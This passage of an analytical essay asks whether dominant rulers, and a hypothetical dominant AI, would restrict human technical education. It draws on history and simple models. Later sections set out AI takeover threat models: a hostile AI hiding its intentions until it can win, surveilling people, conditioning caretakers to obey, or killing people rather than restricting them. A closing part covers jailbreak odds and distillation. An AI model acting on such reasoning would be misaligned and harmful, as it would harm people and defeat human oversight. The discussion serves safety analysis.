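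In 1841, fewer than 5% of working men in England had jobs that strictly required literacy, and the government spent little on schools. As industry came to need people who could read drawings and written instructions, the share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to 74% in 1900. Parliament passed the main Education Act in 1870, before workers were a majority of voters in most industrial counties, so Galor and Moav doubt that workers forced schools on unwilling owners.

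Galor and Moav also studied the vote on the Balfour Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. Members of Parliament from counties with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to support it. But once the calculation accounts for other differences, including party, the effect shrinks by more than half and is significant only at the 10% level. Galor and Moav argue that such counties also tended to elect Conservatives, who mostly supported the Act, so allowing for party may hide part of the effect. That is reasonable, but people also had other reasons to vote Conservative.

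*Inequality in Landownership, the Emergence of Human-Capital Promoting Institutions* (Galor, Moav and Vollrath, 2009) argues that large landowners, by contrast, stood to lose from educating their workers. In their model, schooling makes factory workers more productive but not farm labourers. Educated labourers leave for the towns, those who remain can demand higher wages, and the landowner's income falls. Frederick II of Prussia expressed the same worry in 1779, saying that country people who learned too much would run off to the cities to become secretaries.

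To test the theory, Galor and colleagues compared 41 American states between 1880 and 1940. When the largest farms' share of the land fell by 10 percentage points, school spending per child was later 21–27% higher, depending on which other factors they accounted for. Something else might have changed both landholding and school spending, so they also used the price of cotton to isolate the effect of landholding, since the price affected landholding mainly in states with the right climate to grow cotton. The estimated effect was somewhat larger. But cotton made up over 40% of farm output in much of the South, so its price could have affected school budgets in ways other than through landholding, even after they accounted for average income.

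Land reforms often came with school reforms. In Japan, after the government abolished feudal landholding, school attendance rose from 28% of children in 1873 to 94% in 1903. Galor and colleagues note that landlords who had lost land may have had less reason to oppose schools, or may have lost the power to do so. Landlords who did block schooling usually kept school budgets low, but their motive was close to restriction because they wanted to keep labourers from leaving.

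On these two theories, a plant owner whose robots do the work has no reason to pay for schools or to close them. The owner can increase H by running more copies of an AI model, so schools don't raise the profit on the machines. The owner also has few labourers to lose to the city.

### Rulers who fear losing power

Rulers may also block changes that would make them richer. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that this happens when the change would make it easier to replace them. In their model, a ruler decides whether to allow a new technology or institution that multiplies output by g. Citizens then decide whether to keep the ruler. The ruler's security, μ, reflects how costly the ruler is to replace, and γ measures how much more secure the ruler is if nothing changes. The ruler allows the change if:

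g × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (g − 1)

The term ½ + μ is the chance of keeping power after allowing the change, and the whole right-hand side is the chance after blocking it. Both chances must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the change raises output by 10%, so g is 1.1, and that γ is 2.

| Ruler's security (μ) | Chance of keeping power if the ruler allows the change | Chance if the ruler blocks it | Value of allowing | Value of blocking | Choice |
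|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Allow |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 0.88 | 1.00 | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Allow |

An insecure ruler who holds back the economy gives citizens another reason to remove him, while a completely secure ruler can enjoy the extra income without risk. With these numbers, only rulers whose security is between about 0.17 and 0.41 block the change.

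Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why the landed elites of Britain and Germany, who felt secure, accepted industry, while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted even railways. Foreign threats can change a ruler's mind, as when Russia began to industrialise after losing the Crimean War. The account is plausible, but nobody measured μ for these states, and it is easy to decide afterwards that a ruler who blocked railways must have been moderately secure. The model is also about technology and institutions in general, and it applies to technical education only if educated people are harder to rule or strengthen the ruler's rivals.

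The result is different if the ruler gains nothing from the change (g = 1). A completely secure ruler is then indifferent, and any less secure ruler blocks the change, provided that γ is above 1. The model makes restriction look very likely once people's skills are worthless to the ruler, but it includes no enforcement costs, and a real ban requires inspectors, police and some way of finding out who is teaching whom.

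### Schools that teach obedience

Schooling can make people easier to rule. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that elites feared the masses and wanted primary schools to turn unruly children into well-behaved citizens (Knutsen, *Implications of "Raised to Obey" for the study of conflict and democracy*). Serving industry and improving skills were not, in her view, Western governments' main reasons for introducing mass primary education. Kling, in *Obedience School*, quotes her argument that mass violence makes elites more willing to invest in primary schools because it convinces them that repression and concessions alone won't keep order.

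An earlier study by Paglayan found that education reforms followed social unrest in many countries between 1828 and 2015, according to UC San Diego's *Education systems were first designed to suppress dissent*. The timing supports her view that schools were meant to suppress dissent, though rapid economic change could have caused both the unrest and a demand for schools. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* objects that some mass protests are illegitimate. If so, schools may help children by teaching them to vote instead of riot.

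Galor and Moav partly agree with her. They list social control, religion and military efficiency among the reasons for early schooling, and Prussia made school compulsory long before it had much industry. They disagree with her mainly about the later nineteenth century, when factories needed more skilled workers. Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025) says scholars have not yet agreed on why mass education arose.

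If Paglayan is right, a dominant party might keep schools open for reasons unrelated to technical knowledge. The town's children could learn to read, to be polite to the AI and to report leaks without learning how to dose the water.

### Laws against teaching enslaved people

In 1739, enslaved people in South Carolina rose against their owners in the Stono Rebellion, which left 44 Africans and 21 whites dead. The colony's Slave Code of 1740 set a fine of £100 for teaching a slave to write or employing one as a scribe. *Reading for the Enslaved, Writing for the Free* (Monaghan, 2000) shows that the ban covered only writing, though many historians say it covered reading too.

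Slaveholders had reasons to treat reading and writing differently. Devout Christians wanted enslaved people to read the Bible, but someone who could write could forge a travel pass and escape. The same code restricted owning canoes, breeding horses and beating drums, which the rebels had used to summon others. In 1755 Georgia copied the ban on teaching slaves to write. In 1770 it also banned teaching them to read handwriting, which would have let them read their masters' letters, but they could still be taught to read print.

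From about 1820, slaveholders increasingly saw reading as seditious too. In 1829, the Black abolitionist David Walker published his *Appeal*, which urged enslaved people to resist. On 7 April 1831, Virginia outlawed meetings of free Black people to learn reading or writing, according to the Zinn Education Project's *April 7, 1831*. Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia came four months later, so it can't explain that law, though it did harden attitudes. In North Carolina, a white person who taught a slave to read or write faced a $200 fine, and a person of colour faced 39 lashes or prison, according to newspapers quoted by the Library of Congress (2022).

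Slaveholders restricted only some of what enslaved people could learn. They went on training enslaved blacksmiths, carpenters and barrel makers, whose skills made money for them. These workers had considerable technical knowledge, much of it tacit, but their owners controlled where they used it. The laws restricting enslaved people's education targeted knowledge that helped them escape, organise or read arguments for their own freedom.

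Enforcement was patchy. In Norfolk, Virginia, Margaret Douglass, a white woman, taught about 25 free Black children at home for eleven months before the authorities stopped her. The law allowed up to six months in jail. The jury recommended a $1 fine, but in January 1854 the judge sent her to jail for a month, citing the danger of revolts and abolitionist pamphlets. A *Timeline* of Black education in Virginia says this may have been the first prosecution under the state's 1849 law.

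Enslaved people also evaded the laws, usually at much greater risk. The Searchable Museum describes how fellow workers did Byrd Day's tasks to give him time to learn. Sometimes the slaveholder's own household broke the law. Samuel Williams learned to read and write in South Carolina from white women who owned his father or belonged to a household connected with his family, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Samuel Williams and His World*.

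W. E. B. Du Bois estimated that about 5% of enslaved people could read by 1860. This doesn't show how much difference anti-literacy laws made, because most enslaved people had no school, no books and very little free time anyway. Their owners could keep them from learning just by controlling their time.

### South Africa's Bantu Education Act

Before 1953, Christian missions ran most schools for Black South Africans, with state subsidies. The Bantu Education Act of that year put those schools under the Department of Native Affairs and made it an offence to run an unregistered school for Africans. Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister in charge, told the Senate in 1954 that Africans had no place in the white community above the level of certain forms of labour. He had already questioned the point of teaching mathematics to an African child who could not use it in practice.

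The government wanted these children to be literate because factories, mines and white households needed workers who could follow instructions. The lower primary syllabus therefore covered reading, arithmetic, some English and Afrikaans, religion, gardening and handicrafts. The government fixed its main grant at £6.5 million a year and expected taxes on Africans to cover much of any increase. Many of the youngest pupils attended one of two daily shifts of about three hours each. Yet the number of African pupils roughly tripled in the next twenty years. More children learned to read, while the state spent far less on each of them than on a white child.

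Other laws limited how people could use or gain more advanced skills. Under an act of 1951, Africans could train as builders but could not do skilled building work in white urban areas. Someone who had learned the trade might therefore have no chance to practise it, and people keep tacit knowledge only if they use it. In 1959, Parliament closed the established universities to most Black students and set up separate colleges for them.

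The South African government enforced the Bantu Education Act much more thoroughly than American states enforced their laws against teaching enslaved people to read. It controlled school subsidies, registration and teachers' jobs, so it didn't have to catch people teaching at home. Most missions gave up their schools, but the Catholic Church kept many of its schools going without subsidies, and the Anglican diocese of Johannesburg closed its schools rather than hand them over.

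In 1955, the African National Congress organised a school boycott. Its supporters set up "cultural clubs" that taught children through songs, stories and games, because ordinary lessons would have made the clubs illegal schools. Police raided the clubs, and Verwoerd threatened to shut boycotting children out of school permanently. Parents who needed their children to learn something and be somewhere safe during the day had little choice but to send them to school, and the boycott failed. Determined adults could still study by correspondence through the University of South Africa.

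By the early 1970s, South African employers were short of skilled workers, and the government expanded secondary schooling in the townships. It also ordered many schools to teach mathematics and some other subjects in Afrikaans, which many pupils and teachers knew poorly. In June 1976, pupils in Soweto marched against the order, and police shot at them. Protests spread across the country, and hundreds of people died. Restricting education, which a ruler might do to prevent a revolt, had helped cause one. The government withdrew the order, but the uprising became a turning point in the fight against apartheid.

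### When restriction pays

A simple inequality combines these motives, though it is only an illustration and its numbers are invented. Suppose some people will acquire a skill unless the dominant party stops them. If it allows this, it gains v, the value of skilled people to it, but the chance that they overturn it rises by p, and it would lose L if they did. If it stops them, it gains nothing and spends c on enforcement.

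- Result of allowing the skill = v − pL
- Result of restricting it = −c

Restriction therefore pays when pL is greater than v + c.

| v | p | L | c | pL | v + c | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 110 | Educate people |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 15 | Restrict |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | Leave people alone |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 1 | Restrict |

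When skilled people are worth 100 to the dominant party, it could spend up to 80 on schools and still gain. When they are worth only 5, the same risk of being overturned leads it to restrict them. A party that gains nothing from skilled people but hardly fears them has no reason to pay for schools or police, so it neglects the people under it. But if the loss from being overturned (L) is 100,000, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of it justifies a cheap ban.

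Each skill has its own v and p. A slaveholder could gain by training a blacksmith and still forbid him to write. The owner of the water plant might teach people to weld but keep them away from the control software.

In Paglayan's argument, p can be negative. If obedience lessons lower the chance of revolt by 0.02 and L is 1,000, the lessons are worth 20 to a ruler who has no use for anyone's skills. Restriction can also raise the chance of revolt, as it did in Soweto, so a ruler who counted only inspectors' salaries would underestimate c.

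The inequality also assumes that the dominant party acts as one. A planter with a literate slave as his clerk kept all the benefit, but every planter shared the risk of revolt. If 1,000 planters share the expected loss of 20 equally, his share is 0.02, far less than the 5 he gains. Planters who wanted to stop this had to pass laws restricting one another, which some of their households predictably ignored. If several companies controlled AI, each might likewise profit from selling technical lessons that the companies as a group would prefer nobody sold.

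### The intelligence curse

The third row of the table resembles the future that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that when AI can do people's work more cheaply, governments and companies will get their income from AI and lose their main reason to invest in people. Companies would first stop hiring beginners, then replace more senior staff. Schools, training and public services would decline because nobody powerful would gain from paying for them.

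Drago and Laine base the name "intelligence curse" on the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor and badly governed populations. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar comparison to rentier states. A government funded by oil needs the wells, a few engineers (often foreign) and enough soldiers to guard both.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It already had a strong democracy and an educated population when it found oil, and it has used the money largely for its citizens' benefit. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can prevent the curse. Their remedies include strengthening democracy, preventing AI disasters without concentrating power, and spreading AI tools that make people more useful instead of replacing them. A country that already has free elections might therefore avoid the curse if voters keep their power once their work is no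 longer needed.

Oman is a harder case for the theory, because it has not been a democracy. It began exporting oil in 1967, but in 1970 it still had only three modern schools, with about 900 pupils, all boys. Sultan Said bin Taimur kept the country isolated and distrusted education, seemingly because he thought it would make people harder to rule. His son Qaboos overthrew him in 1970, during a rebellion in the south, and went on to build hundreds of schools. Qaboos wanted a modern state and needed to win people over. Neither man depended on skilled Omanis for most of his income.

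Other Gulf monarchies have spent heavily on schools and universities that they didn't need for oil production, so oil income doesn't always lead rulers to neglect their people. But foreigners make up most of the workforce in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, including many of the people who build and maintain the two countries' infrastructure. A rich ruler can give citizens a good education without making them able to run the systems they depend on.

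Researchers also disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found no sign that oil had reduced democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross argues that oil has made countries less democratic since about 1980. If the curse is weak or recent, the comparison gives less support to predictions about AI.

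AI could also be better or worse for people than oil. It could be better because an oil field stays in one place, where a small group can seize it, while a model can run on many machines and might become cheap enough for a town to own. It could be worse because oil-rich rulers still need soldiers, whose families want schools, and falling oil prices sometimes force rulers to tax their people and listen to them. A ruler with robot guards and a growing AI economy might not need human soldiers or tax revenue from the people.

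### Where the comparison with past rulers fails

Slaveholders, landlords and the apartheid government all needed the labour of the people they kept down. This gave them a reason to restrict education, because they wanted workers who would stay, obey and accept low pay. But they could restrict it only so far, since plantations needed blacksmiths and factories needed people who could read a notice. When South African industry needed more skilled workers, the apartheid government had to expand Black secondary schools.

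If machines supplied the labour, both the motive and the limit would disappear. A dominant party would not need to keep anyone in the fields, but it would also lose nothing by letting technical schools close. It would then take an interest in what people learned only if it cared about them or feared them. How close v is to zero depends on how much machines still need skilled people.

Few large groups in history have had rulers with so little use for their work. One example is Native Americans in the late nineteenth-century United States, where settlers wanted their land far more than their labour. Yet the government schooled many of their children, taking them to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages and taught them farming, trades and housework. Officials wanted to assimilate Native Americans and end their resistance, which fits Paglayan's theory better than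 Galor and Moav's. This is only one case, and the government still had reasons to fear the people whose land it was taking.

Past rulers also had competitors. Industrialists in England worried about French and Prussian technical schools, and a tsar with a backward army could lose a war. A dominant party with no serious rival would not feel this pressure, and one with rivals might respond by building more machines instead of educating people.

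Past rulers also needed other people to help them restrict knowledge. Teachers, clerks, police officers and slaveholders' relatives all had to cooperate, and some of them taught in secret. An AI could do much of this work, which would lower c and leave fewer people involved who might take pity on a pupil. When skilled people are worth nothing to the dominant party, a ban with c = 0.05 benefits that party even in the third row of the table, where pL is only 0.1.

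## Whether a dominant AI would have reason to fear human technical skill

Slaveholders and other rulers restricted education mainly because they expected educated people to escape, organise or revolt. A dominant AI would share that motive only if skilled people could endanger it. In the inequality for when restriction benefits the dominant party, this danger is p, the chance that skilled people overthrow that party. An AI has a reason to fear people in this sense if acting against them would help it reach its goals more reliably, whether or not it feels anything, much as a chess program does better by guarding its queen.

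### Control as a means to most goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that AI systems with very different goals would share some reasons to act. An AI that proves theorems and one that makes steel would both do worse if somebody switched them off, changed their goals or cut their electricity, so both have a reason to prevent these things, even if nobody gave them a wish to survive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, extends this argument to power in general in *The Problem* (2025). It expects a superintelligent AI whose goals have nothing to do with people to seek as much control over the future as it can get.

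The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this assumption throughout their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) but barely defend it. MIRI does defend it, arguing that nobody can finish a long project in a surprising world without persistently working around obstacles, and that this persistence is much the same thing as having a goal. This reasoning is more convincing for an AI that runs a country's power stations than for one that answers questions.

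The AI's goals might also include doing what people tell it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that developers could train AI systems on research tasks that take a person a year, then have those systems build a successor that people could trust with two-year tasks, and so on, so that no system would have to control one vastly more capable than itself. A commenter objects that the Claude model still cheats on one-hour programming tasks, and that people would struggle to tell whether a change had made an AI more obedient or better at evading them. If the method worked, the AI would have no reason of its own to fear anyone, and what people could learn would depend on its instructions.

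### Building a rival

People who have built one artificial superintelligence (ASI) could probably build another. MIRI warns that they could threaten the first "by building a second ASI with a different set of goals". Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but that the next one humanity built could in principle cause trouble.

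The skills that matter most here are designing AI systems, making chips and running large data centres. The town's retired water operator has none of them. She might still be useful to people building a rival AI in secret, because their machines would need cooling water from a source the dominant AI didn't control.

A rival AI built by people would start far behind, since the first AI would already hold most of the chips and would keep improving. The danger to the first AI is therefore greatest soon after it takes over, while its lead is small. It may also face rivals that people don't have to build. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that billions of highly capable AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some might resist it. These agents would worry it more than human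 engineers would, although it might not want the engineers to help them.

### Sabotage

People could also attack the machines. Soares told The Spectator that states should be prepared, as a last resort, to bomb data centres to stop the development of superintelligence. He was talking about the time before an AI takeover, but the buildings would be just as fragile immediately after one.

Breaking things takes little skill. In 2013, gunmen in California cut telephone cables and shot at the Metcalf electrical substation, damaging 17 transformers. Grid operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Technical knowledge helps more with sabotage that nobody notices. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while showing the operators normal readings, which required its makers to know the machines in detail.

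Keeping people ignorant would protect an AI from hidden sabotage better than from crude attacks. Anyone with a hammer can break a pump at the waterworks, but only someone who understands the control software could make the pump run dry while the gauge looked normal. To guard against crude attacks, the AI would need fences, guards and spare pumps, which would also stop some of the experts.

Kraus points out that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that a system far better than people at research might still lose to them if they could cut off its electricity. The greatest danger to it would come from the workers who repair its machines, because they are already inside its facilities.

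### The cost of watching everyone

Enforcement might take very few of a much more capable system's resources. A commenter on Soares's essay estimates that several superintelligent AI police officers for every person would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. This is easy to believe for an AI that had spread into space, since a trillionth of the Sun's output would supply about 46 kilowatts for the surveillance of each of the 8.3 billion people alive today.

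An AI that had only just taken over would find it harder to watch everyone. If watching each person took one 700-watt AI chip, watching everyone would take 5.8 terawatts, and the world now generates only about 3.5 terawatts of electricity. The AI could save power by having each chip watch many people, or by watching only those with dangerous skills.

The AI that could most easily enforce a ban on learning would also have the least to fear from people, because c and p both fall as an AI becomes more capable. Easy surveillance also makes a ban less necessary. An AI that can see what everyone is doing could let people study chip design and step in only if somebody started building a factory.

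### Guarding chips instead of classrooms

A dominant AI could guard a few things that a rival project would need, without watching everyone. MIRI's plan for stopping superintelligence involves tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. A dominant AI could use the same plan against people. Few firms can make advanced chips, so guarding their factories would be far easier than keeping billions of people ignorant.

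The plan has a gap, because people could hide old chips and find ways to do more with them. Suppose that building a rival takes a million chips and that a hidden group has 1,000, which last six years on average and fail at a constant rate. Suppose also that the group's researchers steadily reduce the number of chips they need:

| Time the researchers take to halve the number of chips needed | Time until the group has enough |
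|---|---|
| 1 year | About 13 years |
| 2 years | About 38 years |
| 4 years | Over 1,000 years |

At the slowest rate, the chips fail almost as fast as the methods improve. The slower rates also seem more realistic for a group with only 1,000 chips to experiment on. But an AI that wanted to be safe for centuries could not rely on guarding factories if people remained free to do AI research.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop humans from building superintelligence, have seen the same gap. According to Kraus, their proposed treaty would monitor most high-performance AI chips and also shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a hostile review, says they want nuclear powers to track all AI research closely. A dominant AI that reasoned as they do would ban AI research and control chip making, but it would leave most technical knowledge alone,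 including everything the town needs to run its waterworks.

### Too weak to matter, or too dangerous to keep

MIRI accepts that a superintelligence might be too powerful to see people as a threat. In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to defence and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. If that inconvenience meant losing a thousandth of its resources, its expected loss would be under a trillionth of them. An AI in that position would gain almost nothing by keeping people ignorant, so even a faint preference about how people should live would matter more.

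Christiano thinks an AI would quite likely care at least slightly about people. He argues that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature or honouring gods they don't believe in. Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as making it care properly. *Resources for Chapter 5*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says an AI is unlikely to care "even a small amount", though neither side can test its view on a superintelligence.

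An AI that cared slightly about people might still not protect their education. Soares points out that people who set out to preserve nature might also change it to suit their own ideas, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that was fond of people might keep them cheerful and harmless. Another commenter expects AI systems to learn something closer to respect for the boundaries of beings that already exist. An AI with that attitude would let people run their own schools, even if it wasn't fond of them.

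Soares thinks a frightened AI would kill everyone rather than restrict education, because that would be easier than monitoring people who constantly tried to evade surveillance. He mentions a future in which humanity survives "shackled forever to a low tech level", but considers it unlikely. Christiano agrees that a weak AI might kill people if it had no other way to make sure they were harmless.

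This is a serious problem for the idea that fear would lead an AI to restrict learning. A ban on learning leaves the dangerous people alive and has to work forever. An AI that feared people would choose a ban only if it couldn't kill them, still needed their work or placed some value on them. If Lee is right, machines will depend on the work of millions of people for decades.

### The caretaker's dilemma

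A. Nobody's essay about an AI that keeps a few people to repair it after a disaster raises a harder problem, because repair and sabotage take largely the same skills. Somebody who can restart a dead power station must know what keeps it running, and so knows how to stop it. By contrast, a slaveholder could separate useful skills from dangerous ones by training a blacksmith without teaching him to write. An AI could condition its caretakers to obey, but then they might be helpless with nobody to give them orders.

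Suppose that a solar storm would destroy the AI unless the caretakers repaired the damage, and that sabotage would also destroy it. Let e be the chance of such a storm in a given year, r the chance that the caretakers would succeed, and s the chance that they would sabotage the AI that year. Ignoring their upkeep:

Net benefit of caretakers = e × r − s

In the table, which uses invented numbers, e, s and the net benefit are in chances per million per year.

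| AI system | Caretakers | e | r | s | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Independent-minded | 1,000 | 50% | 100 | +400 |
| Fragile | Conditioned to obey | 1,000 | 2% | 10 | +10 |
| Robust | Independent-minded | 10 | 50% | 100 | −95 |
| Robust | Conditioned to obey | 10 | 2% | 10 | −9.8 |

Conditioning cuts the risk of sabotage by 90% but makes the caretakers of the fragile system almost useless. The robust system is better off without caretakers, conditioned or not. The writer A. Nobody reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, and fears that an AI might consider even a tiny risk from its caretakers too high.

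No one has tested whether conditioned people would fail this way, but the pilots who followed false airspeed readings in the simulator give some reason to expect it. A. Nobody also warns that altering people's genes or brains to make them obedient could damage their ability to solve problems.

A dominant AI may have gentler ways to reduce the danger that its human caretakers will use their skills against it. One, suggested by A. Nobody, is to keep the caretakers few and comfortable, so that they would repair the AI to save their own way of life. Skilled people can be loyal. A hospital's engineers know how to wreck its generators but hardly ever do, because they want the hospital to work. The danger is much greater for an AI whose caretakers have reason to hate it.

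An AI could also divide the knowledge among several people, as armies do when they require two officers to launch a missile. Those people would then have to conspire to commit sabotage. But repairs would also require all of them, and a disaster might kill some or cut them off from each other.

None of these methods helps much with the emergency itself. As A. Nobody notes, caretakers cut off from the AI might begin to think for themselves. While its servers were down, the AI could not watch, persuade or punish them. They could ask what they would get for switching it back on, or decide to leave it off.

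### Dangerous knowledge and a well-meaning ruler

An AI might also restrict knowledge to protect people from each other, as the gatekeeper and the AI Nanny would. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the best-known reason to take this motive seriously. He suggests that there may be a level of technology at which civilisation would almost certainly be devastated unless it became far better at policing and governing itself. For example, new tools might let anyone with basic training in biology kill millions. According to Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, which restates the argument, the hypothesis is an open question, but it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

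The risk depends heavily on how many people have the knowledge. Suppose each of them has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using it to cause a catastrophe. The yearly chance that at least one does so is 1 in 10,000 with 1,000 specialists, but 63% with 10 million biology graduates. A ruler who could reduce this risk only by limiting what people learned would have a strong reason to close biology departments.

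How far the limits would spread depends on what else an attacker needs. Universities teach nuclear physics to anyone who qualifies, while governments keep warhead designs secret and guard enriched uranium and plutonium. This arrangement works because the materials are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world of "easy nukes", in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current. In a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers possible government responses, including banning all research in nuclear physics or eliminating glass, metal or sources of current. Either would restrict far more than weapons design, and the second would leave engineers with almost nothing to practise on.

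Bostrom mainly proposes policing and global governance, rather than keeping people ignorant. An AI that could reliably stop anyone from making a weapon could still let people study biology. Preventing weapon-making this way would require very close surveillance, and whoever carried it out might abuse their power. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, notes that he discusses such dangers himself and treats the case for surveillance as only one consideration.

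Bostrom's hypothesis concerns devastation, which he defines as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. It doesn't justify restricting everything that could hurt somebody. A water operator trained to treat water safely also knows which doses are unsafe, but she could harm one town at most, so a ruler would need another reason to close the course that trains her.

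People who direct an AI might have reason to fear human technical skill, because a rebel who understood the system could perhaps make it obey somebody else. They could describe a ban on studying AI as protection for the public, and that description might be partly true.

### When each side is right

Whether fear would lead an AI to restrict what people learn depends mostly on how much it needs them, how far ahead of them it is and what it cares about.

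| Position of the dominant AI | Most likely policy on human technical skill |
|---|---|
| Needs many skilled people | Train them, but guard the control systems |
| Needs people mostly as hands, and they could still defeat it | Restrict learning |
| Needs nobody, doesn't care about people, and they could still defeat it | Kill them rather than restrict them |
| Needs nobody, doesn't care about people, and is far beyond their reach | Ignore what they learn, though it may destroy them by using up what they live on |
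| Wants to protect people, and can control dangerous materials or acts | Restrict a few subjects, or none |
| Wants to protect people, and can stop them only by keeping them ignorant | Restrict whole fields of science |

An AI would therefore have the most reason to restrict human skills out of fear while it still depended on human labour and was only somewhat more capable than its opponents. But that is also when open restriction would be riskiest, because a ban on engineering courses would warn people while they could still go on strike or cut the power. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to hide its intentions and make itself indispensable until it can win decisively. At the waterworks, it could do that by supplying clean water cheaply until the last human operator retired.

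## How access to knowledge could be restricted, and where restriction leaks

To learn to run the town's water plant, a resident would need equipment to practise on, findings to read, someone to answer her questions, permission to do the work and the desire to learn. A dominant party could interfere with any of these, but each takes some effort to control, and people have got round similar controls before.

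### Computing power and laboratory tools

A dominant party that let people keep their computers could still withhold the most capable software, or the instruments a laboratory needs. This would stop experts who had reached the limit of what they could do by hand, and deprive learners of practice.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already withholds some functions of its model GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company therefore planned to make Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions available first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It says it wants to keep attackers from using these functions while helping people who repair flaws. OpenAI admits that the safeguards will sometimes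 block legitimate work. It also has a commercial reason to let more defenders in, because it counts on selling them its models (Fortune, 2026).

Such a limit is easy to impose. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen every request with another program, whereas keeping people away from microscopes would require a guard at every laboratory. Anthropic, for example, offers one model in two forms with the same weights (the numbers that make up the model). Vetted partners who defend critical software get Mythos 5, and everyone else gets Fable 5, which has extra safeguards.

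People can get past a model's restrictions with prompts called jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. That figure overstates how much leaks, because OpenAI also uses other filters and watches suspicious accounts, and one success might provide only part of what an attack requires.

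A rival can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a safeguard intended to make this harder, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Competitors may catch up even without copying. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI says the most advanced cyber capabilities are unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long.

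A dominant AI would have most reason to guard the skill of building advanced AI, and one company reportedly limits its model's help with that work. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM* (2026) that Opus 5.5 won't help people develop the most advanced language models and passes such requests to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's reported reason is to reduce risk as AI becomes more capable, though a company also has a business reason not to help its competitors. Engineers can still do the work themselves or use another company's model.

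### Secret from the start

The United States has tried to keep the design of nuclear weapons secret since 1946. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about weapon design is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it, whereas other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. The government reads this "born secret" rule as covering even a physicist who works out a design on her own and has never seen an official document.

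In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, set out to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He read encyclopaedias and unclassified reports, visited weapons plants and interviewed people who knew the subject. From these he reconstructed the main ideas for an article in *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. The government went to court, arguing that the article was dangerous as a whole even if he had found every part of it in public sources. The judge doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner, and in March he barred the magazine from printing it.

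The ban lasted about six months. In that time, a researcher working for the magazine's side found a report on bomb design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were designed. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described similar ideas in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional.

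The government's lawsuit confirmed that Morland's guess was close. Secrecy had already failed to stop determined states. Four other countries had tested hydrogen bombs by 1979, though secrecy may have delayed some of them. Morland could not have built a bomb from the ideas alone, because the government still guarded the materials.

It also spent a lot of money on the secrecy it achieved, because thousands of people had worked on the weapons and it had to vet them, guard their papers and review what they wrote. A company whose AI makes a discovery only has to keep a file private.

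### Mathematics from a closed model

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, but outsiders can't use the model that wrote them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and says it is working to release the model responsibly.

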